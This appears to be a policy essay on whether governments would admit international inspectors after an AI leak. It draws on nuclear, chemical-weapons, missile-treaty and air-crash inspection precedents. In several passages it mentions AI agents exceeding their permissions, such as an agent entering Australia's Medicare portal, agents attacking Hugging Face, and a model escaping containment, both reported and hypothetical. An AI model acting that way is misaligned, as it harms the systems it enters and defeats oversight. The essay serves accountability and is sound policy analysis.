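North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex where North Korea seemed to have hidden the waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites.

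North Korea replied that these were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. It also said the agency could not be impartial if it relied on intelligence from the United States, which was still formally at war with North Korea. On 25 February the agency's Board called on North Korea to give access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and blamed the agency's bias and a large American and South Korean military exercise.

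North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and began to negotiate. Under an agreement of October 1994, the United States promised fuel oil and two new reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The agreement let North Korea put off inspection of the two disputed sites until much of the reactor project was complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency had still not inspected either site when North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

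The refusal gave North Korea something to bargain with, because the other side feared the plutonium programme more than it wanted to know about the country's past activities. A country with leading AI might be in the same position if foreign governments wanted its help containing a runaway model so much that they stopped asking how the model got out.

The objection to American photographs was partly sincere, and it would come up again with inspections of AI facilities. The IAEA had made the request itself, but everyone knew the United States had supplied the photographs.

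### Syria: one visit in eighteen years

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up another building there before IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles and the building had been an ordinary military one. It refused a second visit, and access to three other places the agency thought were connected, saying they were military too.

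The agency never formally asked for a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded from the evidence it had that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Bashar al-Assad's government kept blocking the inquiry, and then the civil war made a visit even harder.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. They visited Dair Alzour and a second site in August 2026. Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad* reports that they also received documents they had not seen before. The agency found that Syria had been building a reactor and had a plant to make fuel for it. The Greek news site Insider.gr reports that inspectors also found 73 tonnes of uranium, 55 of them in fuel rods. On 9 September the Board closed the case by consensus.

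In both Syria and Russia, the new leaders had little reason to protect the secrets of the old ones. A change of government could also help in the United States, where a new administration may be happy to publish what the last one hid. But the evidence may be gone by then, because a company may delete its network logs after a few weeks, whereas tonnes of uranium and boxes of autopsy slides can last for decades.

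### Iran: inspectors under fire

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Israel began air strikes on Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. At the end of the month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

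Inspectors visited some undamaged facilities later in 2025, but since a second war began on 28 February 2026 they have inspected only the Bushehr power station, in September. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material. It asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency has been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. Before the strikes, it estimated that the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

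In a joint statement with Russia and China on 18 November, Iran said inspections could fully resume only after the fighting had stopped, the threats had ended and it had credible guarantees against another attack. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that a country cannot suspend a safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). They also accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

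Iran has a good argument about safety. Nobody should send inspectors into a plant that may be bombed while they are inside, and their report on what survived would help whoever chose the next targets. But the safety argument doesn't explain the uranium traces, which the agency was asking about years before the war. It also weakens over time if Iran won't discuss smaller steps.

An AI company that has just been robbed could similarly argue that, until it has fixed the flaw in its security, every outsider who learns about the flaw adds to the danger. That would justify delaying inspectors' access to the details by some days, or requiring inspectors to keep the details secret until the flaw is fixed.

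### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, even though governments have suspected violations. The United States, for instance, has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention.

A state requesting an inspection may fear that the inspectors will find nothing. In July 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China's president, Jiang Zemin, denied it. After weeks of argument, Saudi officials searched the ship at Dammam with American experts present and found no such chemicals. The US government refused to apologise and said it had acted in good faith. The accusation embarrassed the United States and angered China. If an inspection cleared a guilty government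 in this way, it would be much harder to accuse that government again. A requesting state also risks exposing a spy or an intercepted message when it explains its suspicion.

Governments may also hold back from requesting an inspection because they fear retaliation. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. In May, China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and restrictions on beef, wine and coal followed. China said the barley tariffs were a response to unfair pricing, but few people in Australia believed the timing was a coincidence. The accused country can also request an inspection in return, so a government with sensitive chemical plants or AI laboratories of its own may decide that the risk of exposing them outweighs what it could learn.

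Inspection can seem pointless when a government has powerful allies. They can't easily stop a chemical weapons inspection, but they can protect the government from the consequences. In October 2017, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack. Three weeks later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

Governments have used milder procedures instead. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions under the convention about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader. Within days, Russia sent questions back to several of them. The exchange stayed in writing and did not lead to an inspection of any Russian laboratory.

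After many years without a request, the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation, which is another reason not to make it. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of short-notice visits every year, whether or not anyone is suspicious. The American and Soviet inspections under the 1987 missile treaty worked much like this, with each side given a quota it could use without accusing the other. If a laboratory had already received two such visits, a third after a leak would be less insulting.

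### From a finding to the Security Council

When a country refuses inspection, a majority of the governments voting on the IAEA's Board can declare that the country has not complied with its obligations. The Board then reports the country to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and can also cut off technical help. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

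The table shows what happened after four referrals.

| Country and date of referral | Vote in the Board | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 for, 2 against, 4 abstaining | Asked it to stay in the treaty, and imposed sanctions only after its nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
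| Syria, June 2011 | 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining | Passed no resolution on it |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining | Heard the IAEA's director general in October, with little prospect of new measures |

Russia and China voted for the sanctions on Iran in 2006, but twenty years later they and Niger voted against the IAEA board's resolution to report Iran to the UN Security Council (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). The referral came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, so the process would be far too slow for a leak even if nobody used a veto.

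There is one way around the veto, which the Council used when it lifted its sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal of 2015. It agreed that the sanctions would return automatically 30 days after a formal complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China say this had no legal force. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, but the permanent members would be less willing to accept it for themselves than they were to apply it to Iran.

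The threat of referral to the UN Security Council would be weakest against the countries where it mattered most, the United States and China, because both could veto any measure against themselves. Britain and France, where Google DeepMind and Mistral have their headquarters, also have vetoes. A Gulf state that hosted an American company's data centre would not, but it could probably count on the United States to veto measures against it.

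Treaty members can impose some penalties without the Security Council. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW because it had used chemical weapons. Members of an AI treaty could suspend the voting rights of a state that refuses inspection, or bar the laboratory's products from their markets. Since 2022, a veto in the Security Council has also led to a debate in the General Assembly, normally within ten working days. The debate can't force a state to admit inspectors, but the government that used the veto must defend it publicly or be seen to stay silent.

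### What Washington and Beijing object to

No international body has yet been able to make a formal request to inspect an AI laboratory, so neither government is known to have refused one. So far they have objected to limits on AI development and to international control of it.

US Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In September of that year Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 warned that Chinese companies were trying to shape the standards that international bodies set. These American objections reflect a reasonable fear that the United States would keep to an agreement while China cheated, and would lose its lead.

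Beijing is friendlier to international bodies in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks at the UN about an institution to govern AI. But it insisted on respect for national sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI, and it opposed efforts to obstruct other countries' progress. The United States has cut China off from the best chips, so a limit on development could look to Beijing like a way to make the American lead permanent.

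These objections are serious against a cap on training but weaker against an inspection after a leak, which would slow the laboratory's research by a few days at most. The American fear of cheating is even an argument for inspectors, since they would catch it. Ronald Reagan accepted Soviet inspectors on American soil for this reason.

Both governments could object that inspection rights tend to expand. A team that came to examine a theft might soon ask how the laboratory trains its models. The governments could also point out that American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government in the 1990s. Since a promise of good behaviour won't persuade either side, a treaty would have to set strict limits on what inspectors may ask about and take away.

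Inspection rights would also be unbalanced however a treaty was worded, because most countries have no advanced AI laboratory. They would gain the right to inspect others and give up nothing in return. The United States and China could each inspect the other's laboratories, so a bargain between those two is easier to imagine than one with everybody else.

### How much a refusal proves

A refusal suggests that a government is hiding something only if innocent governments usually accept inspection. Supporters of inspection often say they do, but Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and turned out in 2003 to have no stockpiles of banned weapons.

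How much a refusal raises suspicion depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose foreign governments think there is a 20% chance that a country is hiding a serious AI leak, and that a country hiding one would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. A refusal raises their estimate to about 27% if countries with nothing to hide would refuse 60% of the time, and to about 69% if they would refuse 10% of the time.

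Today, a refusal from Washington or Beijing would prove very little, since both would probably refuse on principle. Under a treaty, a member's refusal would be stronger evidence that it had something to hide. Once a government had promised to admit inspectors, and the rules protected its commercial and military secrets, it would have few innocent reasons to keep them out. The Corfu Channel judgment, which allowed circumstantial evidence, gives some legal support for drawing this inference.

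Foreign governments can protect themselves without first deciding who is guilty. If a host country won't let anyone check whether a model's weights have been stolen, other governments can assume they have, warn their hospitals and power companies, and ask data centres to look for copies. Taking these precautions unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to respond to a real theft.

A government that refuses entry could still make a later inspection possible by ordering the laboratory to keep its logs and publish a hash of them. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the government or its successor ever let inspectors in, they could use it to check that nobody had altered the logs since the refusal.

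## When governments let inspectors in

Some governments have let inspectors into sites they had kept secret for years. They did so to clear their names, because a rival had agreed to admit inspectors in return, because they had lost a war, or because their industries needed foreign customers. Which of these reasons could persuade a government after an AI leak depends largely on who is asking for access.

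### Britain asks for a second opinion

On 4 March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. His daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell gravely ill. Britain blamed Russia, and Russia suggested that Britain might have made the poison itself.

After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to check its findings. Britain used a clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets members ask for technical help, so it didn't have to make the formal accusation that starts a challenge inspection. An advance party arrived 15 days after the attack, and the full team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018).

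The team took little on trust. It checked the patients' official photo identification before taking their blood, collected its own samples from places that might still be contaminated, and took a share of the samples British officials had gathered. According to the OPCW's account of the case, four laboratories on its approved list did the analysis, and no member state took part in the technical work. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The public summary doesn't name the chemical or its maker. The chemical's name is in a classified report, which Britain asked the OPCW to share with every member. Britain also called an Executive Council meeting to hear the results, where the UK delegation to the OPCW (2018) praised the mission as highly professional.

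Britain gained a finding that other governments could accept without trusting a British laboratory. The finding probably mattered less than Britain had hoped, because more than 20 countries had already expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the results came out. Britain also kept control over who took part. Russia proposed a joint investigation, but only six members of the Council supported this.

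Australia could do the same with its Medicare portal. Because it controls the portal, it needs no American permission to invite outside experts. They could copy the logs, compare them with the government's own copy, and put the details of any software flaw in a classified report. But they would see only the evidence on the victim's side. Nobody inspected a Russian laboratory after Salisbury, and experts in Canberra could not learn from the portal why OpenAI's agent had gone there.

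A major power seems most likely to invite inspectors after an AI leak from one of its own laboratories if foreigners suspect it of something worse than carelessness. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by American intelligence and prepare to retaliate. The US government would then have a strong reason to prove that the break-in was an accident, and its own word would not be enough. Companies can also see the value of an outside check. OpenAI gave METR, an American research group that tests AI models, access to records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

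### Two governments open old files

Romania's communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was overthrown in December 1989. His successors discovered that scientists had secretly experimented with separating plutonium from used nuclear fuel. On 29 April 1992 the new government reported this to the IAEA and asked for a special inspection, the same procedure that North Korea refused ten months later.

The inspectors confirmed that the experiments had taken place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992). The agency treats eight kilograms, 80,000 times that amount, as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency's Board heard the result seven weeks after Romania's request. The secret work had broken Romania's agreement with the agency, so the Board had to report the country to the Security Council.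 It did so "for information purposes" only and thanked the Romanian government for coming forward.

Romania gained a clean record and lost very little, since the blame fell on a regime that no longer existed. A government can be in a similar position after a leak from a private AI company, because it can admit the leak without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. This would be harder if the laboratory worked for the armed forces, or if officials had known about the weak security and done nothing. An AI treaty could encourage governments to come forward by promising them the mild treatment Romania received if they reported a leak before anyone else did.

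South Africa built six nuclear bombs and most of a seventh, then took them apart before it joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in July 1991. The IAEA's inspectors started work that November, but the government didn't tell them about the bombs for 16 months. According to South African History Online, growing international scrutiny made the secret impossible to keep. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, and two inspectors who happened to be in South Africa visited some of the weapons facilities the next day.

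The inspectors then had exceptionally good access. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government opened every facility they asked to see, including some not on its own list, and gave the agency a standing invitation to return. The inspectors saw the vaults that had held the bombs, went through thousands of operating records from the uranium enrichment plant, and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives a participant's account of this campaign and those in Iraq and Libya.

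But on 17 March, a week before his speech, de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March. He had a respectable reason, because bomb designs are dangerous to keep. The inspectors themselves later recommended destroying the remaining design drawings, after waiting three months in case they still needed the archives. Still, South Africa had decided which records the inspectors would find before it invited them.

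The loss of the documents did limited damage in South Africa because the uranium was still there. Inspectors could work out how much the plant could have produced and compare that with what the government had declared. If an AI laboratory's logs are lost, there is no equivalent material to check, so anyone judging an invitation should give more weight to when the government ordered the company to keep its records than to how many rooms inspectors may enter.

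South Africa wanted other countries to believe that its bombs were gone as it tried to end decades of isolation. It got most of what it wanted when the agency reported that it had found "no indication" that any sensitive parts of the weapons remained usable. Hans Blix, the director general, called the invitation and the offer of full access "vital" to that outcome, but he also explained that the inspectors had chosen their words carefully because categorical statements were impossible in such work (IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*). An AI company hoping that inspectors would clear it would get a similarly guarded statement, and might decide that an inspection wasn't worth the trouble.

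### Living outside each other's factories

The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors although they did not trust each other. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came into force on 1 June 1988. A month later, 24 American inspectors moved in beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and on the same day 22 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors.

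The Americans were worried because the treaty banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20, but Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with an almost identical first stage. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. American inspectors could not enter the factory, but they could weigh and measure railcars leaving it and scan what was inside them. Eight times a year they could also have a missile canister opened to look inside, as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains.

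The United States had no comparable factory and offered the plant at Magna "for reasons of reciprocity", so the Soviet inspectors probably learned much less than the Americans did. But they got equal treatment, which mattered a good deal to both sides. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that in the first weeks at Votkinsk, American and Soviet officers repeatedly discussed whether each country was treating its guests as well as the other was.

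The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections each a year, falling to 15 after three years and 10 after eight. Inspectors could use these visits, 185 for each side, only at bases and other sites that the two governments had listed. The United States had originally wanted much broader rights. It dropped the idea in August 1987, when the Soviet Union said it would accept inspections anywhere, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right at sensitive American plants.

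A list of sites would be enough for most AI leaks. The United States and China could each list their largest laboratories and accept a small foreign team stationed outside them. In an emergency, the team would not need visas or flights and could immediately ask the company to preserve its logs.

The missile treaty also let each side check some of the other's missiles without entering its bases. During the treaty's first three years, either side could ask for a display at a base for certain long-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to slide open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open. It had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request so that satellites could photograph them. Both countries had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, all ten promises of this kind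 are in treaties between two countries.

A laboratory could make a comparable display by showing how much data left its network on the day of a suspected theft. But a log is much easier to fake than a missile, because an engineer can change the numbers, so the two governments would have to install a sealed meter that both trusted before any incident.

Reciprocity depends on both countries having something to lose. After a leak from an American laboratory, only the United States would be embarrassed, and it might well resent admitting inspectors when China did not have to. The treaty could let the United States choose a Chinese laboratory for a visit of the same length. The visit would inconvenience a company that had done nothing wrong, but so did the inspections at Magna. Australia could not make this bargain because it has no comparable laboratory to open in return.

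The arrangement at Votkinsk and Magna lasted as long as the treaty allowed. It ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Either country could have left the treaty at six months' notice, but neither did during the 13 years of inspections. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile that had not existed when the inspectors were there.

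### Iraq under orders

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. In April the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles as a condition of the ceasefire. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the country together with the IAEA, and severe economic sanctions would stay in place in the meantime.

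Iraq had to accept unlimited inspections of any facility and let the inspectors question anyone they chose. As Kelley describes, it had no say over the inspectors' nationality or equipment. No government has agreed to such terms voluntarily. Under these terms, the inspectors found and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and took apart the nuclear programme, even though Iraq obstructed the work for years.

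The sanctions on Iraq were supposed to end if it complied. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that disarmament alone would not be enough to lift them, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate.

Iraq also suspected, correctly, that some of the inspectors' work was serving American intelligence. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that from 1996, operatives secretly monitored Iraqi military radio during inspections to find out where Iraq was moving or hiding banned weapons. The CIA decoded the messages, and the United States gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and reportedly kept the rest. American officials said Iraq was to blame because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime (Arms Control Today).

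A second eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM didn't know about, reportedly collected information that had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999). An American official told Gellman of The Washington Post that Washington had not wanted to rely on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". Washington therefore chose not to tell UNSCOM's two successive leaders, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler.

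Journalists disagreed about how much harm this did. Vest and Madsen (1999) claimed that the spying revelations finally killed UNSCOM. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, blamed Iraq's refusal to disarm and the growing split in the Security Council. The dates support Scoblic, since the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the most damaging stories appeared over the next three months. But the stories made it harder for the inspectors to return. The Los Angeles Times' *Furor Expected Over Report on Iraq Inspectors* (1999) predicted that they would strengthen Baghdad's case against the inspectors, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, it put the new inspectors on the UN's payroll, whereas governments had lent and paid for many of the old ones.

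The new team entered Iraq in November 2002, after resolution 1441 had offered the country a "final opportunity" and while American troops were gathering nearby. This time Iraq let the inspectors in almost everywhere, and they found no stockpiles of banned weapons in more than 700 inspections. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and a government that expects an attack whatever the inspectors find has little reason to admit them.

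Nobody could force the United States or China to admit inspectors after an AI leak, because both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. The United States, however, could probably force a Gulf state to open a data centre to inspectors by threatening to stop chip sales.

The risk of spying would be greater at an AI laboratory than it was in Iraq, because the governments with the most experts to lend would also have companies competing with the one under inspection. An AI inspectorate would need its own staff and equipment. It could accept intelligence from governments but should give them only its published findings. A laboratory that knew what had happened in Iraq would still want to search the inspectors' laptops.

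### How countries share a crash investigation

Countries routinely investigate air accidents together, without threats or bargaining over whose factory to visit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets out the rules in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes, called the "state of occurrence", must open an inquiry and normally leads it. It must also protect the wreckage and notify the other countries involved as fast as it can, even if it doesn't yet have all the details.

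Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists four other countries that may join the investigation: those where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. Each may send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers, often engineers from the manufacturer. A country can also ask the host to leave the wreckage undisturbed until its representative has seen it, and the host must do so as far as is practicable.

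In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia led the inquiry, American investigators took part with help from Boeing, and French specialists read the flight recorders because Ethiopia didn't have the equipment. The arrangement gave Ethiopia expertise it lacked and gave the United States a place in an inquiry that could ruin one of its largest exporters. Boeing needed to know what had gone wrong because regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX.

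The annex also makes cooperation less risky. An inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and any legal proceedings must be separate. Engineers will say more when they are helping to prevent another crash than when they expect a lawsuit.

Annex 13 does not override a refusal. If the country where the accident happened neither investigates nor hands over the inquiry, the country where the aircraft is registered, or failing that another country connected to the aircraft, may ask in writing to take over. If it gets no answer within 30 days, it should investigate with whatever information it has. But according to a note in the annex, this doesn't necessarily give it a right to visit the site or see the wreckage.

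Cooperation is weakest when the state leading the inquiry is a suspect. In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Because the aircraft had crashed in Iran, Iran led the inquiry into its own armed forces, and six months passed before specialists in Paris read the flight recorders. Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, says that recent accidents involving suspected attacks have raised doubts about whether inquiries were independent. From November 2028, new provisions will encourage, but not require, states in this position to hand the inquiry to another country or invite outside observers.

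### An agent in Australia, its computers in Ireland

No AI agreement in force assigns roles of this kind. Suppose an agreement copied them from aviation. An American company trains a model in California and runs it as an agent in a data centre in Ireland. The agent opens confidential files on a government server in Australia. The table shows which country would have each role and what evidence it would hold.

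| Role in aviation | Country in the example | Evidence it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence, where the accident happens | Australia | The server's record of which files the agent opened |
| State of the operator, where the operator has its main office | United States | The agent's instructions and the company's decisions |
| State of design and of manufacture | United States | The weights, the training records and the safety tests |
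| State of registry | None, since no country keeps an international register of models | None |
| Location of the remote pilot station, which has no separate role | Ireland | The agent's activity logs and the network traffic |

Australia would lead the inquiry because the harm happened there. Aviation applies the same rule when harm crosses a border. In December 2024 a Russian air-defence missile damaged an Azerbaijani airliner over southern Russia. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, so Kazakhstan led the investigation.

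Annex 13 is harder to apply to the AI example because of where the evidence is. After a plane crash, most of the evidence is in the state of occurrence, the country where the crash happened, and other countries want to come and see it. In the AI example, Australia has only its server records, and nearly everything else is in California or Ireland. Annex 13 would entitle Australia to relevant information from the US and Irish governments, which is more than it had when it learned about the real agent in its Medicare portal, but it would not entitle Australian investigators to enter the company's offices.

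Aviation has already had to deal with part of this problem because of drones. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilot may be in another country. The investigator in charge should have "unhampered access" to all relevant material, explicitly including the remote pilot station and any recordings of the data link. A data centre running an agent is much like a pilot station, so an AI agreement could use almost the same wording. It would also have to specify who gives investigators access when the data centre is abroad, which the drone rule leaves to cooperation between the two countries.

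The drafters could instead define the state of occurrence as the country where the developer lost control, in this case the United States or Ireland. Australia would then take part as a victim and could send a representative to the laboratory. That would bring an Australian much closer to the evidence, but it would put the developer's government in charge of an inquiry that might embarrass it. Two linked inquiries would be better, with each government leading the one on its own territory and entitled to send a representative to the other. The American inquiry would need an independent investigating body, as Annex 13 requires for aviation, but the United States has none for AI.

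An agent that broke into servers in 40 countries would create 40 states of occurrence. It would then make sense for the operator's country to lead and for the victim countries to choose a few representatives between them.

Stolen weights pose a different problem because nobody knows where the copy is. When investigators can't establish that an aircraft crashed in any country's territory, the state where the aircraft is registered leads the inquiry. An AI agreement could copy this rule if governments first agreed to register their most capable models. The state of registry would then be clearly responsible for investigating a theft, even if the thief's location was never found.

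The no-blame rule would suit an agent that escaped from a test environment through a software flaw, because other developers could fix the same flaw. It would suit a theft less well, because if American investigators suspected Chinese hackers, they would not want a Chinese representative reading the logs. A treaty would have to let the host exclude a country it had good reason to suspect, though China would call any such exclusion a pretext.

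Whether countries would accept the arrangement depends on trade. OpenAI wants to sell to Australian hospitals and ministries, so it has a commercial reason to let an Australian representative see how its agent went wrong. Australia has a reason to be fair, because it wants to keep using the product. This interest is much weaker between the United States and China, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China. The missile treaty is a more promising precedent for those two countries than the aviation rules. An aviation-style agreement would probably exclude military AI, as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft.

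### The governments that send invitations

These cases make access look easier to get than it is, because governments with more to hide rarely invite inspectors. Britain was the victim of the crime it wanted inspectors to examine. Romania was reporting what a fallen regime had done, and South Africa had already dismantled its bombs and shredded the paperwork.

Inspection visits can give a misleading picture when governments with something to hide are less likely to allow them. Suppose that 100 countries have an AI leak and 30 of them are hiding something serious. Half of the other 70 invite inspectors, but only a tenth of the 30 do. The inspectors receive 38 invitations, and in 35 of those countries they find nothing worse than the leak itself. Somebody who studied only the visits would conclude that governments are open and honest, even though the inspectors got into just 3 of the 30 countries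 where they were most needed.

A single government can also let inspectors see some programmes and not others. South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, and no international body verified that it had ended those. An AI company might likewise show inspectors the server a model escaped from but keep them away from the team that had warned about it.

A government with a great deal to hide will sometimes let inspectors in, as Libya did in 2003. That October, Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium enrichment to Libya, which was already holding secret talks with Britain and the United States. In December Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme and invited inspectors in. The programme was no longer secret, and Libya wanted an end to sanctions, most of which the United States lifted the following year.

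Once a copy of the model appeared online, a government that had covered up the leak might decide to let inspectors in, as Libya did when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme. But it would also consider what later happened to Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Rebels killed him in 2011 after a Western bombing campaign, and North Korea has cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep its own weapons.

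## Domestic law: getting inspectors into a private company

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but international inspectors didn't visit an American commercial chemical plant until May 2000. The government had promised other countries that inspectors could come, but no law required plant owners to let them in. Congress passed such a law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department took until the end of 1999 to write the detailed rules.

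A government that agreed to an inspection of a private AI laboratory could not simply let the inspectors in, because a treaty binds the government and not the company. To get a foreign team into a private building, the government normally needs a statute that puts a duty on the owner, and a national authority to receive the inspectors' request. The owner must then consent or a judge must issue a warrant before officials escort the team inside. Without the statute, entry depends on the owner's consent, even if the head of government has invited the inspectors.

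A treaty can bind the United States without being enforceable in American courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row, because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas didn't have to comply, since Congress had never made such rulings enforceable in American courts. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August. A company that wanted to keep inspectors out would probably cite this case first.

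### Why American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector walked into an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to inspect the working areas. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about him. Nobody had, and his company had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so Barlow turned him away.

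In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, but it made inspection warrants easy to get. Instead of the kind of evidence the police would need, a safety agency can show a judge either that it chose the business under a neutral general plan or that it has specific evidence of a violation. Routine visits to AI laboratories chosen by lot from a list would easily pass this test. An inspection after a leak would need specific evidence, because the laboratory would have been singled out.

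The court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for a few industries that the government has long regulated closely. In 2015 it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards. AI development is unlikely to be added, because it is subject to almost no federal rules. A treaty couldn't remove the need for a warrant either, because American courts don't let treaties override the Constitution.

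Eight days after the Barlow decision, the same court issued a ruling that would help inspectors more. Police had searched the offices of *The Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, for photographs of demonstrators who had injured officers. Nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime, but the court allowed the search because the police had reason to think the evidence was there. On this reasoning, a judge could issue a warrant to search the servers of an AI company that was the victim of a theft.

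### From the notice to the front gate

Title 22 of the U.S. Code contains the American rules for chemical inspections. The State Department, which serves as the national authority, sends the owner a written notice with the inspectors' names, the dates and the reason for choosing the site. For a challenge inspection, the notice also includes the requesting state's evidence or reasons.

The government must then ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. An executive order assigned the Commerce Department to obtain and execute these warrants, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The judge normally hears only the government's side and must issue the warrant promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site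 has to report its chemicals and that the OPCW followed its own procedure in choosing it.

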